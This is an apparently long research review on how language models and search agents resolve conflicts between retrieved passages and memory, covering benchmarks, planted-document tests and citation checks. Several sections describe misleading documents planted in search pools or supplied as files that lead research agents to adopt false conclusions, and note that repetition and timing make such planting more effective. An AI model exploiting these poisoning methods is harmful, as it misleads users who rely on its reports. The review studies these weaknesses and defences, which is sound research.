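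| Model | Right, closed-book | Right, with passage | Repeated its closed-book answer | Right, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 4.4% | 68.0% | 6.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 5.5% | 83.2% | 8.5% | 79.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.4% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.8% | 80.5% | 9.6% | 87.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | not given | 51.5% | 10.1% | 71.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.5% | 63.7% | 19.1% | 74.5% |

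gpt-oss-120b repeated its closed-book answer 19.1% of the time, but some of those answers were right. Its closed-book answer was correct for 11.5% of the questions, and a correct passage would not contradict those answers. If the model kept them all, about 7.6% of its answers repeated a wrong memory. The same subtraction gives 3% or less for the other four models with closed-book figures. These rates are close to ClashEval's.

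The models missed many more answers than that, so most of their errors had another cause. At least 31% of gpt-oss-20b's answers didn't match the right answer, its closed-book answer, or a plausible wrong answer the researchers had prepared for other tests. Some of these may be refusals or answers cut off by the length limit.

For facts that had changed, the second prompt raised accuracy for four of the six models, by 20 points for gpt-oss-20b. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that asking models to consider change "does not improve factual accuracy". That statement does fit a separate test with stable facts such as birthplaces, where the models accepted false passages about as often as before. Stating the date and the cutoff could therefore help a developer whose passages are mostly newer than the model.

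#### Strong memories

How firmly a model holds its answer also matters. Li and colleagues measured this by asking a question in seven different wordings and grouping the answers that agreed. If $N(c_i)$ of the $n = 7$ answers fall in group $c_i$, the memory strength is

$$S(Q) = \sum_i \frac{N(c_i)}{n} \log \frac{N(c_i)}{n}$$

Seven matching answers score 0, the maximum, and seven different ones score about −1.95. If one answer differs from the other six, the score is −0.41. The paper's "high" group starts at −0.25, so it contains only questions that the model answered the same way all seven times.

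The researchers then gave each model one sentence supporting a different answer and had it choose between that answer, its own and "uncertain". Models kept their own answer more often when their memory was stronger. GPT-4 did so 50.0% of the time on Natural Questions, which covers mostly well-known subjects, and 13.3% of the time on PopQA, which covers more obscure ones.

Wording had a surprisingly large effect. Here is how often GPT-4 kept its answer on Natural Questions when the evidence was longer:

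| Evidence | Kept its own answer |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 50.0% |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3% |
| Three sentences with added detail | 39.9% |

(The last row comes from a slightly smaller set of questions, where the one-sentence figure was 48.8%.) Paraphrases add no evidence, so they should hardly change the answers of a model that weighs evidence well. They would work just as well for someone trying to plant a false claim.

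As in the 2021 work, the evidence was invented. For example, the model remembered that a television season had 23 episodes, but the sentence it was given put the number at 15. GPT-4 was therefore often right to resist, and its 50% is not an error rate. Claude 3.5 kept its own answer only 2.0% of the time but chose "uncertain" 41.6% of the time. Choosing "uncertain" seems reasonable when one unsourced sentence contradicts something the model knows well.

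#### When the wrong answer is already in the conversation

Models seem less likely to correct a wrong answer once it appears in the conversation. Pagadala and colleagues collected wrong answers that models gave without retrieved passages, then inserted them into conversations as if the model had just given them to the user. They then supplied passages containing the right answer. A confident earlier answer ("The answer is...") lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points compared with the same passages and no earlier answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Each model's memory was the same in every version, so these losses are in addition to any effect of memory alone.

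Walters and colleagues looked inside three models for signs of this competition. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and a method called the logit lens turns the model's internal state at each layer into scores for possible next words. The researchers asked for an athlete's club with and without the current Wikipedia page, and measured how the page changed the score $s$ of each club:

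$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = s(\text{new club} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{new club} \mid \text{no page})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = s(\text{old club} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{old club} \mid \text{no page})$$

When Qwen3 8B answered with the new club, the page had raised that club's score by an average of 9.46 over the upper third of the layers and lowered the old club's by 7.39. When it answered with the old club, the page had raised the new club's score by only 3.42 and lowered the old club's by only 2.41. In these failures, the new club ranked higher at first, but the old club overtook it in the last layers. The same late reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b, but in Gemma 4 31B the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

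So a page can affect a model's internal state without changing its answer. But both versions of the prompt began with a list, labeled as what the model knows about the athlete, that included the old club. The page was therefore competing with the old answer in the prompt as well as in the model's memory. The researchers also did not test whether altering the late layers changed the answer, so the reversal may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

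#### Memory without copying

Memory can affect how a model reads a passage even when the model doesn't repeat a remembered answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, wrote 12 questions on each of 100 Wikipedia introductions. They then made fictitious versions by replacing the names, dates and numbers while keeping the structure and the reasoning the same. All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. (The 15.7% in the abstract is for one model on one type of question.)

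If models were answering from memory instead of the text, their wrong answers should have matched the real-world facts. Only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions did. Fully fictitious documents leave a model little to recall, though, so they mainly test whether familiar material is easier to reason about. Replacing only some of the details tests conflict between text and memory more directly. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards 50% and partly recovered beyond that. Models are apparently less accurate on a document that alters facts about familiar people than on one that is entirely invented.

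### Do search agents only confirm what they remember?

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues more broadly that search agents often use the web to confirm answers they already have in memory. Its first evidence is how well models do without the web. On BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions meant to require long searches, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly with no tools. This measure is generous because it counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right.

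The researchers next let six models search the BrowseComp-Plus collection after removing every document that supported the right answer. The average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with search, and MiniMax's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers' interpretation is that the agents relied on search to confirm their guesses and did poorly when they found no confirmation.

Other explanations fit the result at least as well. If an agent could name the right answer without searching but no longer did after reading unhelpful pages, those pages had displaced a correct memory, which is closer to over-reliance on retrieved text than to under-reliance. Many of the remaining documents were also "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not support the answer.

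The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that followed the search prompt and found no support should often have declined to answer, whereas guessing improves the score when each question allows four attempts. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5 abstained in 2.0% of cases with no passages and 41.8% with passages that lacked the answer. Gemma abstained in 8.5% and 57.8%. The comparison is not exact, because the versions without passages always included a suggested answer. Nemotron almost never abstained in either case, so abstention would not explain the drop for every model. Running both conditions with the same instructions, and counting refusals separately from wrong answers, would largely settle how much the instructions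 and refusals contributed to the drop.

Other results in *LiveBrowseComp* support its claim more directly. More than half of the agents' queries were built on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in retrieved text. This is weaker evidence of under-reliance than it seems, because working out a candidate answer from the clues and then checking it is also a sensible way to search. A clearer sign is that when a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

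The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on them closed-book. With search, 11 models scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. The paper's results table lists drops of 14 to 36 points, while its abstract gives 25–40. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so memory very likely accounts for a good part of the models' higher BrowseComp scores. In most of those cases memory helped the agent find a correct answer, and the drop does not measure how often an agent rejects a correct page.

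## How do models that search the web handle sources that disagree?

Search agents often accept a false answer that one page states outright, even when they have found records that point to the true answer. On everyday news questions, the more common problem is that the search returns the wrong page or nothing useful.

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers chose the passages, but a search agent decides for itself which passages to read, what to copy into its notes, and when to stop searching. Products sold as "deep research", for example, search for many rounds and then write a long report. An agent can stop before it finds a page that contradicts its current answer. It may also copy a false claim into its notes without the details that made the claim look doubtful, such as who published it.

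### A false summary against true records

*DRNoise*, a test from July 2026, measures what happens when one false document is added to an otherwise sound collection. It has 100 questions about invented organisations. For each question, the researchers wrote two chains of records that lead to the same answer, though no single record states it. They added the records to the BrowseComp-Plus document collection and ran each question twice, once without any false document and once with an extra document that directly states a wrong answer.

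One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and no late arrivals among its three deliveries that month. The first chain works like this:

1. A vendor directory matches codes to names: V-73 is Brindle Components and V-18 is Orison Fabrication.
2. Other entries give the date on which each vendor's certification expires.
3. Shipping records give the scheduled and actual arrival of each delivery.
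4. Only Brindle Components meets both conditions.

The second chain reaches Brindle through payment accounts and gate records. The added document, a short trade-press review, names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. An agent can reject the review by finding one late delivery or a lapsed certificate for Orison. To establish that the answer is Brindle, the agent must also rule out the other suppliers.

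These are the averages of three runs. The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly without the false document.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
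| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because it started with so few correct answers. GPT-5.4's score also fell from 70% to 22% in a different agent program, MiroFlow, so the result does not depend on a single program.

Unlike ClashEval, *DRNoise* does not test conflicts between a passage and a model's memory, because the models had no memory of these invented organisations. The models failed because they preferred a direct claim to indirect evidence. This is not over-reliance as defined earlier, since their closed-book answers were never right.

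#### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent can end up with the false answer because it never found a record that refutes it, or because it found one and ignored it. If $r$ is the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops, the probability $d$ of giving the false answer is

$$d = (1 - r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

where $\delta_0$ is the rate of false answers when the agent has found no refutation and $\delta_1$ is the rate when it has. More searching can raise $r$, but it does nothing about $\delta_1$.

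When the false document was present, GPT-5.4 searched 4.5 times per question instead of 7.1 and collected a complete chain of records for 16 questions instead of 45. It still found at least one true record in all 100 runs with the false document. In the run that the researchers analysed most closely, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 68 questions and had a complete chain for only 10 of them. It may still have found a refutation for some of the other 58, since one record can be enough.

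The researchers read three of the failed runs in detail. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, although the records it had seen fit both answers. In another, also about suppliers, it ran nine searches. By the seventh, it had records that settled the question, showing that Palisade Coatings qualified and that a Rook Machining delivery due at 11:30 arrived at 12:06. The agent still answered Rook Machining. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so it is not known how common each kind of failure is.

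The paper also includes a proof that a bigger search budget cannot fix an agent that stops too soon. Suppose that a refutation takes $m$ steps of progress, that each search makes a step with probability $p$, and that the agent stops before any given search with probability $s$. With an unlimited budget, its chance of reaching the refutation is

$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^{m}$$

For an agent with $s = 0.2$, $p = 0.5$ and $m = 3$, that is about 30%. These values are invented, and the researchers did not estimate the real ones. However, the agents in the test could call the search tool up to 100 times, and GPT-5.4 used fewer than ten calls on average.

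#### What helped

The researchers tried several changes with GPT-5.4. The baseline is the single run they analysed, in which the model answered 12 questions correctly with the false document present.

| Change | Correct, out of 100 | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Prompt to verify the answer before giving it | 28 | 69.1% |
| Prompt to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
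| Prompt to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0% |
| A report stating the true answer replaces one chain | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records placed in the prompt, no searching | 91 | 8.0% |
| False claim comes from an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim comes from an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |

The prompts that scored 67 and 64 both warn the model about summaries that state an answer directly, which is the kind of error being tested. A developer who did not know what kind of error to expect would get a score closer to 28. The scores also come only from cases where the summary was wrong, so they don't measure how often the same warnings would make an agent reject a correct summary.

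It may be reasonable to rely on a trade publication that answers the exact question if nothing contradicts it. But GPT-5.4 could usually detect the contradiction when all the records were in the prompt. It then answered 91 questions correctly, including at least 59 of the 68 it had lost. Its main weakness was therefore in how it gathered evidence and when it stopped, although the Rook Machining case shows that it could also fail to use evidence it had found.

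The model's answers followed the forum post less often than the trade review, but the post was also worded more cautiously, so the difference in source may not be the whole reason.

### Misleading documents in research reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied long reports on 100 research tasks, rather than the short answers that *DRNoise* requires. They ran two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three different models each, and added documents supporting a false conclusion to the pool the agents searched. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

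None of the reports reached the false conclusion when there was no misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more misleading documents had little further effect, with the rate peaking at 61.0% for three documents and falling to 58.3% for five. The researchers checked for only one specific false conclusion per task, so reports written without a misleading document may still have contained other errors.

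They then varied the documents and how the agents met them:

| What varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Authority of the institution named as the source | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social post 37.5% |
| Place in the search results | front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |
| When it entered the work | before research 40.5%, during 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

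Whether a source looked like a research paper mattered more than the standing of its institution, and search rank hardly mattered. Timing had by far the largest effect. When the misleading material arrived early, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion about half as often as DeerFlow (27.7% against 53.3%), but when it arrived just before writing, WebThinker adopted it slightly more often (87.7% against 83.3%). WebThinker condenses what it reads and drafts its report section by section, so later reading probably displaced some of the early misleading material, which could not happen when that material arrived last. This suggests that agents drop false claims more because later material displaces them than because they reject them.

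Google's Gemini Deep Research had similar problems, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The rate fell to 8% when the documents came from low-authority sources, a much steeper drop than for the open-source agents. Zhu and colleagues supplied the documents as files because they could not alter Gemini's web search. A model may reasonably trust a file from its user more than a web page. People who deliberately publish misleading pages could exploit the same weaknesses.

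#### Models that reject a document and then use it

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, asked to judge only that document, all classed it as misleading. The five included the three models that ran the agents. One of these three, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, had classed every document in the test as misleading, yet adopted the false conclusion in 65% of its DeerFlow reports and 60% of its WebThinker reports.

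The 100% detection rate can't be fairly compared with the 60% adoption rate, because the filter guaranteed perfect detection by removing every document that even one of the five models failed to identify as misleading. The filter also doesn't measure how often these models would call a true document misleading, so a model that rejected everything would pass.

Despite this objection, the models could find out that these particular documents were false. The agents were able to search for the same disproof, but in most cases they either didn't or failed to act on it. An agent writing a report has many sources to get through and no instruction to doubt any of them, whereas a model asked about one document has only that document to check. The open web may also be harder than this test, because the filter removed the most convincing documents.

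Asking for checks partly helps. The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first was a prompt, given before research began, telling the system to treat retrieved information as unverified until other sources supported it. The second was another agent, running on the same model, that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
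| Prompt before research | 37–57% |
| Checking agent after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both worked best for two of the models, but Intern-S1-Pro did worse with both (62%) than with either one alone (57% and 58%). The checking agent searched the same pool as the first agent, so it could find the misleading documents again and take them as confirmation.

### Questions that produce conflicting results

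These two studies planted their false documents. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions written so that an ordinary web search tends to return conflicting or unhelpful pages. Its hardest set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that five models of the time failed on all 10–15 attempts.

OpenAI's o3 scored 14.4% on Seal-0 and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Later scores are higher:

- In February 2026, Wizwand's *Agent Capability Evaluation on SEAL 0* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 53.4% and GPT-5 at 51.4%.
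- In May, Wizwand's *Complex information-seeking on Seal-0* (2026) had a system called Argus at 56.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 42.5%.
- On 20 August, the top score in AnotherWrapper's *Seal 0* (2026) was 57.4%, for Kimi K2.5.

These websites collect scores from different evaluations, and GPT-5's two results are eight points apart, so small gaps between models mean little. The questions are also public, and Pham and colleagues warn that they cannot stop agents from finding the dataset online. Still, models have clearly improved a lot on these questions since o3.

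People also find these questions hard. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on 50 questions from Seal-Hard, a larger and slightly easier set. The best researcher scored 64%, and o3 scored 28%.

Disagreement between sources explains only part of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered 20.5% of Seal-Hard questions correctly when it searched for itself. When Pham and colleagues gave it only the pages that support the right answer, it still answered only 48.0% correctly.

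DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, answered 22.4% of Seal-Hard questions correctly without search results, but only 11.0% with Google results in its prompt. The drop was almost the same whether the results conflicted (23.6% to 12.5%) or contained no right answer (20.9% to 9.1%). It was largest on questions about facts that never change (32.9% to 15.2%), so much of the drop probably came from questions the model could already answer from memory.

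Pham and colleagues also report that letting models reason for longer does not reliably improve accuracy and can lower it. The lack of a reliable gain is well supported, but the evidence for lower accuracy is weaker. Accuracy for o4-mini fell from 6.3% at low effort to 4.5% at high effort, or from seven correct answers to five on 111 questions.

### Order and repetition

The way passages are arranged can affect which one a model relies on. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting passages, without any searching. GPT-5 scored highest when the passages described different points in time (68.0% correct) and when some contained misinformation (61.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest when the passages used reasoning that led to different conclusions, but it got only 44.3%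 right.

For other sets with no single right answer, such as articles taking opposite sides of a political question, the models had to write a balanced summary. Yang and colleagues estimated each passage's contribution by measuring how much less likely the summary's text became without that passage. All seven models favored the first passage. When the passages described different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's summary. These sets had about three passages each, so an equal share would be roughly a third. When the passages gave opposing viewpoints, the first accounted for 35.0%, compared with an equal share of just over a fifth.

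The models' internal states seem to reflect the conflict. A simple classifier could usually distinguish conflicting sets of passages from consistent ones using Llama's internal states, though this doesn't prove that Llama uses the information. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal states to even out the influence of the passages. Llama's accuracy on passages from different times rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. The stronger gpt-oss-20b improved only from 63.2% to 64.1% on those passages, but it rose from 35.7% to 45.7% on passages whose reasoning led to different conclusions. Uneven attention to the passages therefore probably causes some of both models' errors.

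Other studies found much smaller effects of order. Search rank made a difference of less than two points in Zhu and colleagues' tests, and Pham and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they changed the position of the one useful page among up to 30 unhelpful ones. Order may matter most when several passages are equally suitable, and less when an agent is looking for a single fact.

Repetition is a bigger worry, because many web pages copy each other. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, with about nine web passages for each. Naphade gave four models up to ten passages that opposed the answer each had given without sources. The passages either came from different pages or were rewordings of a single passage. In all four models, the rewordings changed the answer more often (70–77%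 of cases) than the passages from different pages did (63–68%).

Ten versions of one page provide about as much evidence as one page, so a careful reader would give more weight to ten different pages. Repetition may not be the only reason the rewordings were more persuasive, though. The different passages were raw web text, and an automated rating classed three-quarters of the whole collection as weak evidence, while the rewordings were clean prose written by a language model. A fairer test would have a model rewrite the different passages too. With only one or two passages, Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer more often when they came from different pages. Li and colleagues' earlier result with GPT-4, where paraphrases of one sentence worked better than added detail, does support Naphade's explanation.

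Naphade also concludes that larger models are harder to sway, but the measure behind this looks unreliable. It is meant to be the average size of the change in a model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 70B it is 0.0074, which is hard to reconcile with the model switching sides on 12.1% of questions. The figure is close to the difference between the model's average answers before and after reading, in which moves towards "yes" and "no" cancel out.

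The models detected conflicts between passages about 90% of the time, but they were much worse at identifying which passage had influenced their answers. When prompted to pick the passage whose removal would change its answer most, Llama picked correctly for 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing. Users therefore can't rely on a model's own explanation of why it followed one source over another.

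### Finding the right page and reading it

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using multiple-choice questions in six languages about each day's BBC News stories. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 got 85.0%. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was about 16 points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from options.

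Three language models then sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant enough | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Used another source with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| Overrode the evidence it had retrieved | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, group or place | 4.5% | 0.5% |
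| Misread the right source | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The first two causes make up 71.5% of errors. The last four, which are roughly failures of reading, make up 11%. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the figures for the smaller categories are rough, but the gap between errors in finding sources and errors in reading them is too large to be explained by that disagreement. It is less clear how many errors are due to the search engine and how many to the model, because the model writes the queries and picks the sources.

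The second row shows a case where sources disagree. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping reports put them at 10–12%. The test treated the BBC's number as the truth, so chatbots that found the English reports and gave the higher figure were marked wrong, although their answer was faithful to its source and might be correct. A better answer would give both figures. Chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, at 79.3% against 89–91% in the other languages, and for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site.

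Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots nearly always answered correctly once they had the right source. This seems to contradict *DRNoise*, where the agents always had true records and still failed. The difference is probably that a news article usually states the fact in question, while the agents in *DRNoise* had to combine records to find it. GPT-5.4's rise from 12 to 63 right answers when a report stated the truth directly fits this explanation.

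Work on smaller agents also separates finding evidence from reasoning about it. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SeekBench, which scores each step of a search instead of only the final answer. It checks whether an agent's reasoning follows from what it found, and whether the agent tries a better query after poor results and answers only when it has enough evidence. Across 28,493 runs, Shao and colleagues found that agents trained to search by trial and error gathered evidence well but struggled to reason from it. All the agents were built on a 7-billion-parameter model, so stronger agents may not show the same gap.

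Sometimes a user's question conflicts with sources on the web. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of their US and Canada questions to make the premise false, and added an answer option for insufficient information. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on the ordinary versions fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected it in 78% of cases but gave the right final answer in only 46%, so it often detected the problem and still answered incorrectly.

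## How can one tell whether an answer came from the passage or from memory?

As the Berlin example showed, a correct answer with a supporting citation may still have come from memory. If the page changes, the model may repeat the old answer and still cite the page. Asking the model where its answer came from is not much help, because Naphade found that models are poor at identifying which passage influenced them.

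Researchers check whether the cited pages support the answer, change the passages to see whether the answer changes, or study what happens inside the model. Citation checks cannot show what caused an answer. Changing the passages comes closer to showing this and works on any model, while studying a model's internals requires access to its parameters.

### Checking the citations

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined two widely used scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited passages fully support. Let $\phi(C, s)$ equal 1 if the passages $C$, read together, imply the statement $s$, and 0 if they do not. For an answer with $n$ statements,

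$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(C_i, s_i)$$

Citation precision penalises padding. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it:

$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

Precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a fully supported statement. Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first cites passages A and B, where A fully supports it and B adds nothing. The second cites passage C, which does not support it. Recall is 1/2 because only the first sentence is fully supported, and precision is 1/3 because only the citation to A counts. A model trained to detect whether one text implies another judges whether the citations support each sentence. It agreed with people 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

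One of the paper's baselines shows that these scores can't establish where an answer came from. ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions closed-book, and a separate program then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each statement. Citation recall was 26.7%, so over a quarter of the statements written from memory passed the test. When ChatGPT had five passages to read, recall was 73.6%, but its answers were only slightly more correct, with 40.4% of the expected short answers compared with 38.3% closed-book. Low recall is therefore only a warning sign that an answer came from memory. A better matching program would probably pass more of the closed-book statements, since Gao and colleagues found that closed-book answers were often correct but worded unlike any retrieved passage.

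#### Planting a phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues, who separated a citation that supports a claim from one that produced it, also tested how carefully a model chooses its citations. They used Command R+, an open model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
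2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They add the bare phrase to the end of a different document, with no facts around it.
4. The model answers again with the altered document among its passages.

The altered document does not support the claim any better than before, so a careful model should not cite it for the phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Model cited it for the phrase |
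|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes "up to 57%" of citations as post-rationalised. That figure is the highest of three rates from a test with altered documents, not the rate for ordinary citations. One of the three rates, 12%, counts only the 936 cases in which the second answer repeated the phrase, and the other two probably have the same restriction. Khan and Bhuyan's estimate of one in seven is closer to the rate for ordinary citations.

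The results are good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that it answered from memory. The page that originally supported the phrase was usually still among the passages, so the model could have read the answer there and then cited the altered document as well. Cohere's pipeline also has the model pick the documents to cite before it writes the answer, and some of the wrong citations may come from that step. Wallat and colleagues tested a compressed version of one model with one pipeline, and call for tests on more models.

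Walters and colleagues counted "unfaithful" citations in 1.0–9.4% of answers from frozen search results, but they use the term for a different failure, in which the cited page contradicts the answer.

### Changing the passage

A more direct test is to change the passage and ask again. If a page says Berlin is Germany's capital and the model answers Berlin, a tester can replace Berlin with Munich throughout the page. If the model then answers Munich, it can read the page and will follow it over its memory. If it still answers Berlin, it relies on its memory when the two conflict.

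Neither result fully shows where the original answer came from, because the original page did not conflict with the model's memory. A model might rely on a page that agrees with its memory and reject one that doesn't. Removing the page has a similar weakness. If the model still answers Berlin, it can answer from memory, but it may not have done so when the page was there.

#### Strict, mixed and closed-book answers

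In April 2026, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, compared answers under three sets of instructions. They split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, which they call facets. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each facet strictly from five retrieved passages, then with both passages and memory allowed, and then closed-book. If A and B stand for two different answers, the comparison can be read like this:

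| Strict | Closed-book | Mixed | Likely source of the mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | the passages |
| A | B | B | memory |
| A | A | A | could be either |
| No answer | B | B | memory, perhaps because the passages lack the answer |

Elchafei and colleagues classify evidence as "overridden" when the strict answer fails but the mixed or closed-book answer succeeds. Depending on the model, this happened for 12.5–38.2% of medical facets and 32.1–47.1% of facets from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia. Evidence "failure", where the search found nothing relevant, averaged only 7.0% for the medical facets and 5.8% for HotpotQA. They conclude that models ignore good evidence four to seven times as often as the search fails to find any.

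That conclusion is probably too strong, because the "overridden" label also fits the last row of the table, where there may have been no evidence to override. In the paper's main example, one facet is whether Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy, an American football award. The strict answer was a refusal, and the mixed and closed-book answers were correct. The paper labels this evidence as overridden, but its explanation describes the retrieved text as insufficient to fully support the answer.

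The failure rates also suggest that the label does not measure what the search found. If it did, the rates should be nearly equal, because all three models received passages from the same search. On medical facets, however, the failure rate was 20.6% for Gemini, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama.

In an example of the opposite kind, GPT-4o mini was asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. It correctly answered "Serb" closed-book, declined to answer when told to use only the passages, and answered "Bosnian" when it could use both. The passages very likely changed its answer, even though it had not found one in them when restricted to them. A facet with this pattern would count as overridden evidence, although the passages had displaced a correct memory. Having a person check whether the passages contain the answer would remove much of this confusion.

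#### Small changes with large effects

Telling whether an answer came from the passage or from memory requires knowing the model's closed-book answer, the one it gives without the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters by stating a false fact and then asking about it. The smaller models hardly ever gave a book's true author, but this doesn't by itself show that they were following the text. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, both older families of open models, named no author correctly even without the false statement, so they had no memory of the right answer for it to override.

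The result also depends heavily on the wording of the test. With the same false statement, switching between a plain question and a format that began with "Of course" changed Qwen3-14B's share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80.

Even irrelevant text changed how often models followed the false statement. Inserting about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text made some Qwen3 and Ministral models follow the false statement less often, by up to 28 and 39 percentage points respectively. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves with another, and developers should run these tests with the exact prompt their product uses.

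### Looking inside the model

An attention head moves information from earlier words in the text to the word the model is processing. Each layer has many heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much to take from each earlier word.

A feed-forward layer comes after each set of attention heads and processes the model's internal state at each word separately. Earlier research suggests that these layers store much of what a model learned in training.

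Researchers can record the activity of a model's internal parts while it answers, which shows what activity tends to accompany an answer from memory. To find out whether a part causes the model to answer from memory, they have to alter that part and see whether the answer changes.

#### Recalling and copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete the sentence by copying "Google" from the prompt or by recalling "Apple" from memory. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, favored the false word in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Pythia 6.9B did so in about 70%.

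The researchers first used the logit lens, described earlier, to see how each head affected the scores of the two words. Two of GPT-2's 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the contribution towards the true word. Surprisingly, both took their information mainly from the false word in the prompt. They helped the true word by lowering the false word's score rather than raising the true word's.

The researchers then altered the heads to test whether they affect the answer. When they multiplied by five the weight that the two GPT-2 heads gave to the false word, the true word won in 50% of cases instead of 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised the true word's rate from 30% to 50%. Disabling the two GPT-2 heads cut the rate from 4.13% to 0.65%. In these models, then, the heads help determine which answer wins.

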